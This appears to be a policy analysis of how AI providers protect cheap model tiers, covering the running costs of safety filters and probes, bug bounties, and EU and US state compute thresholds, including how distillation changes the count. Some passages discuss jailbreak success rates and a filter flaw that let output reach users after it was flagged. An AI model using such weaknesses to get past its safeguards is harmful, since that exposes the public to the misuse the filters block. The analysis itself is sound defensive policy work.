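A simple model shows why the first check matters so much on a cheap tier. Let *p* be the model's price per million tokens, *f* the cost of the first check, *F* the cost of the full filter and *e* the share of traffic that reaches it. Then

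added cost = (*f* + *eF*) / *p*.

The numbers in this table are invented. The full filter costs $0.10 per million tokens, the small filter costs $0.01, and the probe costs so little that its cost is rounded to zero.

| Filter | $10 model | $0.50 model |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter on all traffic | 1% | 20% |
| Small filter on all traffic, full filter on 5% | 0.15% | 3% |
| Probe on all traffic, full filter on 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

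A filter's cost is always 20 times as large a share of the budget model's price, because that price is 20 times lower than the flagship's. Whether the provider can afford the filter depends on the size of that share. Suppose the provider makes a 10% profit on the budget model, or $0.05 per million tokens. Running the full filter on all traffic would cost twice that profit, while the two-filter cascade would cost 30% of it and the cascade with a probe 10%.

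Anthropic estimates that its filter system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which was a flagship priced at $15 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of Haiku 4.5. If prices follow computing costs, the same system would add about 15% to the cost of running Haiku 4.5. A second estimate is about 5%. It assumes a filter built from Haiku 4.5, which would add about 89% if it read all of Haiku 4.5's traffic, by the same arithmetic as for Haiku 3.5, but which reads only 5.5% of exchanges. The true figure could lie outside this range, because suspicious exchanges may be longer than average and nobody has published the share that a probe on Haiku would pass to the filter.

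An overhead of 5% to 15% is noticeable in a business with thin margins, but it is small compared with recent price cuts. Haiku's input price has fallen by 90% since October 2025, and Luna's has fallen by the same percentage in two steps since June 2026. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens on short prompts, so a 5% overhead would add half a cent.

The filter can also get cheaper along with the model. Anthropic builds its full filters from Haiku models, so a filter rebuilt from each new Haiku would cost a fairly steady share of the model's price. If Anthropic kept an old filter while cutting the model's price to a tenth, that share would rise tenfold. Haiku 5.5 has weapons filters, so Anthropic evidently considers their cost acceptable even at the new price.

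The cost of human review is much harder to reduce. If a system blocks 0.05% of exchanges, a million exchanges produce 500 blocks, and reviewing them at a hypothetical $1 each would cost $500. At the average lengths in Anthropic's sample, a million exchanges bring in about $2,200 on Haiku 5.5 and $179,000 on Claude Fable 5.2, so the reviews would take 22% of the revenue from Haiku and 0.3% from Fable. Providers can reduce this cost by reviewing only accounts that trigger the filters repeatedly, but human review is where low margins are most likely to weaken a budget tier's protection.

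### Costs that a provider pays once

Writing the rules, generating training examples and hunting for jailbreaks cost the same however many tokens the provider later sells. These costs can therefore be a smaller share of a cheap model's revenue than of a flagship's, if the cheap model's total sales are higher. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took 700,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Suppose a provider sells 1 trillion flagship tokens at $10 per million and 40 trillion budget-model tokens at $0.50 per million. The $1 million would be 10% of the flagship's revenue but only 5% of the budget model's.

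Models from the same provider can share much of the work of building a filter, because the rules and training examples do not depend on which model it guards. Anthropic has used filters built from Haiku to protect both Sonnet and Opus. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the whole system's strength depends mainly on the filter, so attacks on a guarded flagship also provide evidence about a budget model behind the same filter.

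Each model needs its own probe, but training one is cheap. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their examples and found that more did not help. If OpenAI's activation classifiers are as easy to train, their absence from Luna would save little money. Difficult cases can cost more. Google's researchers found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

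Each tier also needs its own test of the finished product. During the bug bounty on the early prototype, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer. A filter that works on the flagship could fail in the same way on a cheaper model if engineers connect it differently.

### Evidence on spending by tier

Anthropic's two papers on its filters do not break down safety spending or staff by model tier. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. In safety reasoning, a language model checks content against a written policy. OpenAI often starts with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks. It also uses the tool for images and video and does not split the 16% by model, so the figure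 is weak evidence of how much a cheap text model receives.

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute differences in protection to capability rather than price, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 5 hacking safeguards similar to those on two Opus models that are more capable, because all three are far weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic explains that it sometimes skips human uplift trials on models behind the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping the trials also saves money, but that is not the reason Anthropic gives.

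Luna's 80% price cut at the end of July 2026 offers a weak test of these explanations. OpenAI released a new version a few days later, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* records the same safeguards as before. If filter costs had been a major constraint, OpenAI would have had good reason to remove some filters when it cut the price. But OpenAI may have planned the price and the safeguards together, and Luna already had fewer filters than its sibling models.

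Bug bounties show a clearer difference. In the campaigns that the two Anthropic papers describe, the filters guarded versions of Sonnet and Opus, and Haiku was used only to build those filters. The reason may be risk more than money, because Haiku 4.5 did not require the stricter weapons protections at the time. Anthropic now lists a bug bounty among the standard measures for models that do require them, and it treats Haiku 5.5 as one of those models. But participants in a programme that covers Haiku may still rarely attack it if they prefer to test the flagship.

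Without access to budgets, outsiders have to rely on what they can see. A filter on a cheap model shows that the provider has accepted some running cost, but it is weak evidence of how strict the filter is. Anthropic used the same basic method for a system that refused 44% of traffic and for one that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. A long list of automated tests may take less work than a few days of testing with outside experts. A provider may forgo outside testers to save money, or because it has good evidence that the model is too weak to need them.

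Providers could make these signs more useful without revealing their finances. For each tier, they could publish the share of traffic that reaches the full filter, the share they block, and the attack success rate with the filters on. If that rate were low for a budget model, the model would be well protected even if the provider had spent very little on protecting it.

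## What laws and company frameworks require for a less capable sibling

Providers can often decide how much to test a budget model. The main AI safety laws apply to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and a budget model may fall below that threshold while the provider's flagship is above it. Even if the budget model is above the threshold, European rules allow lighter treatment when it resembles a model already assessed, and US state laws largely let the company choose the tests.

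### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A general-purpose model below this threshold still needs technical documentation and a public summary of its training data, but not these safety evaluations. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

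A provider can argue that a budget model above the threshold doesn't belong in that category because it is not among the most advanced models, but it must support this with evidence such as benchmark scores. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because a filter reduces a risk without showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. As flagships improve, the standard for "most advanced" rises, so this argument may become easier to make for budget models.

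The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### How distillation changes the count

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Take an invented budget model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training took about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the threshold.

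If the model learned from a larger one, the provider must also count the computation used to generate its training text, unless that text is public. Suppose the larger model has 500 billion parameters and generated 2 trillion of the training tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total of 7.4 × 10²⁴ is still below the threshold. If the larger model generated ten versions of every text and the provider kept only the best, all ten count, which brings the total to about 2.5 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

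The computation used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. This avoids counting the same training run again for every student, but the total can then badly understate how much the student gained from the teacher.

The guidelines do not specifically address the method Google has described for Flash, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each token. If the hypothetical teacher had to process all 30 trillion tokens to produce those probabilities, that alone would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This computation probably counts toward the threshold, because the general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities and the exemption covers only the teacher's training. Two distilled models of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they were distilled differently.

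A post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025), counts the original model's training computation towards its distilled and quantized variants. That makes sense for a quantized copy, because its parameters come from the original training run and the Commission treats anything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. But for a distilled student with its own training run, the blog's reading conflicts with the exemption for the teacher's training.

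### Lighter duties under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety rules, which include lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI.

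The provider first needs a reference model that has passed a full risk assessment. It must also have sent a report on that model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 is exempt from both requirements. In either case, the provider must know the model well and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

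The new model must then meet three conditions for the type of risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their tendencies and safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

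The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

A provider that meets the conditions can skip independent outside evaluations before release. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, update its report every six months or publish a summary of it.

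Campos illustrates the clause with Anthropic's tiers. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and protects the others similarly, it will have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller two. This somewhat understates the remaining work, because the provider must still assess the smaller models' risks, though it needn't repeat work that remains valid. It must also send the AI Office a report on how each model meets the conditions.

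The public may never see that explanation, because a provider that uses the clause for a budget model does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary. Saving experts' time is a good reason to skip an outside evaluation, but a much weaker reason to withhold a summary that the provider could take from a report it has already written.

The Code separately exempts a model from its security rules, which guard against theft, if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Many budget models could qualify as open models improve. This exemption is easier to defend, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

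### Trying the conditions on real siblings

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI has used the clause for a budget model, but their published results show how demanding its conditions are.

Gemini 3.6 Flash would have trouble meeting the benchmark condition if Google used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference, because it beat Pro by 21 points on machine-learning engineering, a gain that is hard to call minor. That result is relevant because the Code's list of risks includes loss of control through models that create or improve other models. Google might still be able to use the clause for chemical and biological weapons, since providers can apply it to one risk at a time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a better candidate because it trailed Pro on most measures.

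For Haiku 4.5, the result depends on which model is the reference. Sonnet 4 was on the market before July 2025 and had the same level of protection as Haiku, but Haiku scored higher on one long virology task. Using the more capable Opus 4 would probably make the benchmark condition easier to meet. But Opus 4 had stricter protections against weapons misuse, so Anthropic would have to show that Haiku's lighter protections did not materially increase the risk.

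Under the same condition, OpenAI would have to explain why GPT-5.6 Luna without activation classifiers is no riskier than Sol. This would be harder for biology than for hacking.

### One definition in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the definition in California's law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. That definition is nearly identical to those in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January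 2027.

All three definitions count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an existing model. A provider that makes a budget model by fine-tuning or pruning its flagship therefore has to include the flagship's training. This does not apply to a student model trained from scratch on the flagship's answers, because its developer has not modified the flagship. The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model's total would be less than one-eighteenth of the American threshold.

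New York's RAISE Act, as the governor originally signed it in December 2025, also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the process cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive* (2026). The amended Act, signed in March 2026, dropped that clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A court deciding whether the final law covers distilled models would have good reason to treat the deletion as deliberate.

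The three ways of making a budget model therefore lead to different counts:

| How the provider makes the model | What counts in the EU | What counts in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing the flagship | The flagship's training and any later training | Probably the same |
| Training a new model on the flagship's unpublished answers | The new model's training and the computation used to write the answers | Probably only the new model's training |
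| Training a new model without a teacher | The new model's training | The new model's training |

A budget model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations needs no safety report under any of the three laws. New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements, but it probably couldn't extend them to smaller models because the law applies only to frontier models. The Illinois Senate's bill encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their other models. Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois law requires annual audits, which check whether a company follows rules written for its frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

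Providers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the current Luna, Haiku or Flash models are covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above the compute threshold at only a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Budget models may therefore come under the laws because developers use more computing power, even if the rules don't change.

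In SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Starting with frontier models is reasonable, because a rule for every small model would also burden developers whose models pose little danger. But the drafters were thinking mainly of computing power and company size, and a distilled model can gain much of its ability without using much computing power of its own.

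### Company frameworks and the law

Even for a model above the threshold, the state laws don't prescribe particular tests. Under the New York law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it identifies and handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the assessments it made under that framework. The developer also explains in the framework how it decides whether a changed model is different enough to need a new report. If it breaks its own rules, it can be penalised up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

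The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but little reason to promise more tests of a cheap model. A company whose framework allows it to rely on another model's results can do so and comply fully. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, to cover events such as a weapons attack or cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A budget model could be much worse than its flagship at handling harassment or self-harm, and the law would not require the company to disclose it.

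The three frameworks in force in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), were version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies have applied their frameworks to cheap models differently:

| Company | Tests of the cheap model itself | Results reused from other models |
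|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated tests of Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Stronger models' results, to help rule out help with new kinds of weapon for Haiku 5.5 |
| OpenAI | High-level biology tests of GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol's results, to justify skipping the Critical-level biology tests |
| Google DeepMind | Full tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, and hacking tests of two earlier Flash models | Pro's results for most earlier Flash and Flash-Lite models |

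All three companies decide how much to test mainly by capability, so a model's weak refusals would not by themselves trigger a full assessment.

The EU's Code gives companies less discretion. A company must justify when it will run quick tests during a model's development, and must complete a full assessment before release. It must also update its report if new training, tools or computing power at the time of use undermine the original case that the model is safe.

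### GPT-4.1 and two meanings of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions in April 2025 without a system card, saying they were not frontier models. OpenAI uses that term for models that advance the most capable technology available, while the state laws use it for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In a similar release today, California would require a report on the large model if its training took enough computing power, even if the model did nothing new and the company called it ordinary. Its mini and nano siblings would probably need no report if they had small training runs of their own. The laws would therefore help least with the two cheapest models.

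Because GPT-4.1 was on the market before July 2025, the EU's Code would in principle let OpenAI use it as the reference for a later model, provided OpenAI had no reason to think GPT-4.1's risks were unacceptable. The later model could then avoid outside testing even though GPT-4.1 was released without a system card. This is a transitional rule, and few companies will want to compare a new model with such an old one, but the drafters could have at least required published results for the reference model.

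The safety addenda that OpenAI has since published for Luna probably go further than the state laws require.

### Expensive models without a card

Gaps in documentation also affect the most expensive products. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the system card covered only Thinking, although Pro did better on several difficult benchmarks. GPT-5.2 Pro had also come out without its own card. Two outside researchers who accidentally ran a biology benchmark on that model noticed that it did considerably better than they expected from the ordinary version.

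OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier "pro" models. It wrote that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so o3's card covered the safety details. The GPT-5 card describes the pro version as the same model using more computation to answer, for example by running several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI considered the ordinary version's safety results strong proxies for the pro version's, but still tested the pro version on biology because the model was close to a danger threshold.

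That exception is sensible because extra computation can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected to the lack of a system card for o3-pro, saying a system card should cover the whole system. He argued that if OpenAI thought new tests weren't worth the time, it should have said so openly. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's own results in the tables.

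OpenAI's argument is stronger for refusals than for capability. An attacker can already ask the ordinary model the same question many times and pick the best answer, so a pro version may add little danger. But a product that automates this is easier to use, and only testing can show how much better its answers are.

The state laws are poorly suited to this case because they count computation used in training, not computation at the time of use. A pro version would need a new report only if it counted as a substantially modified model, and the company largely decides whether it does. The EU's Code lists more computation at the time of use as a possible reason to update a report. A pro version also couldn't easily qualify as "similarly safe" if it scored higher than the ordinary model on dangerous skills.

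### Should capability decide how much testing a model gets?

The practical case for lighter testing is strong. Under the EU's Code, an appropriate period for evaluating most of the major risks is at least 20 working days. Google published its model cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash only 20 calendar days apart, which is probably too little time to evaluate each update fully.

But a capability test doesn't measure how often a model refuses to use its skills. With outside filters off, severe biology jailbreaks worked 15 times as often on GPT-6 Luna as on Astra. If a successful attack on Luna yielded half as much useful help as one on Astra, the average attempt on Luna would still yield 7.5 times as much.

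That calculation matters less for harms that require a minimum level of expertise. If half the help isn't enough to make a weapon, getting it more often may not make the attacker dangerous. It matters more for fraud, harassment and phishing, because attackers can do damage with a modest model and each additional success adds to the harm. Testing less capable models more lightly is therefore easier to justify for the rare, extreme harms that most of these rules address than for everyday misuse.

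Providers can reuse the results of a long weapons study when the evidence shows that the cheaper model is less capable, but still run refusal, jailbreak and prompt-injection tests on every tier. Computers can run most of those tests, and OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6 show that a provider can run many of them on three tiers before launch.
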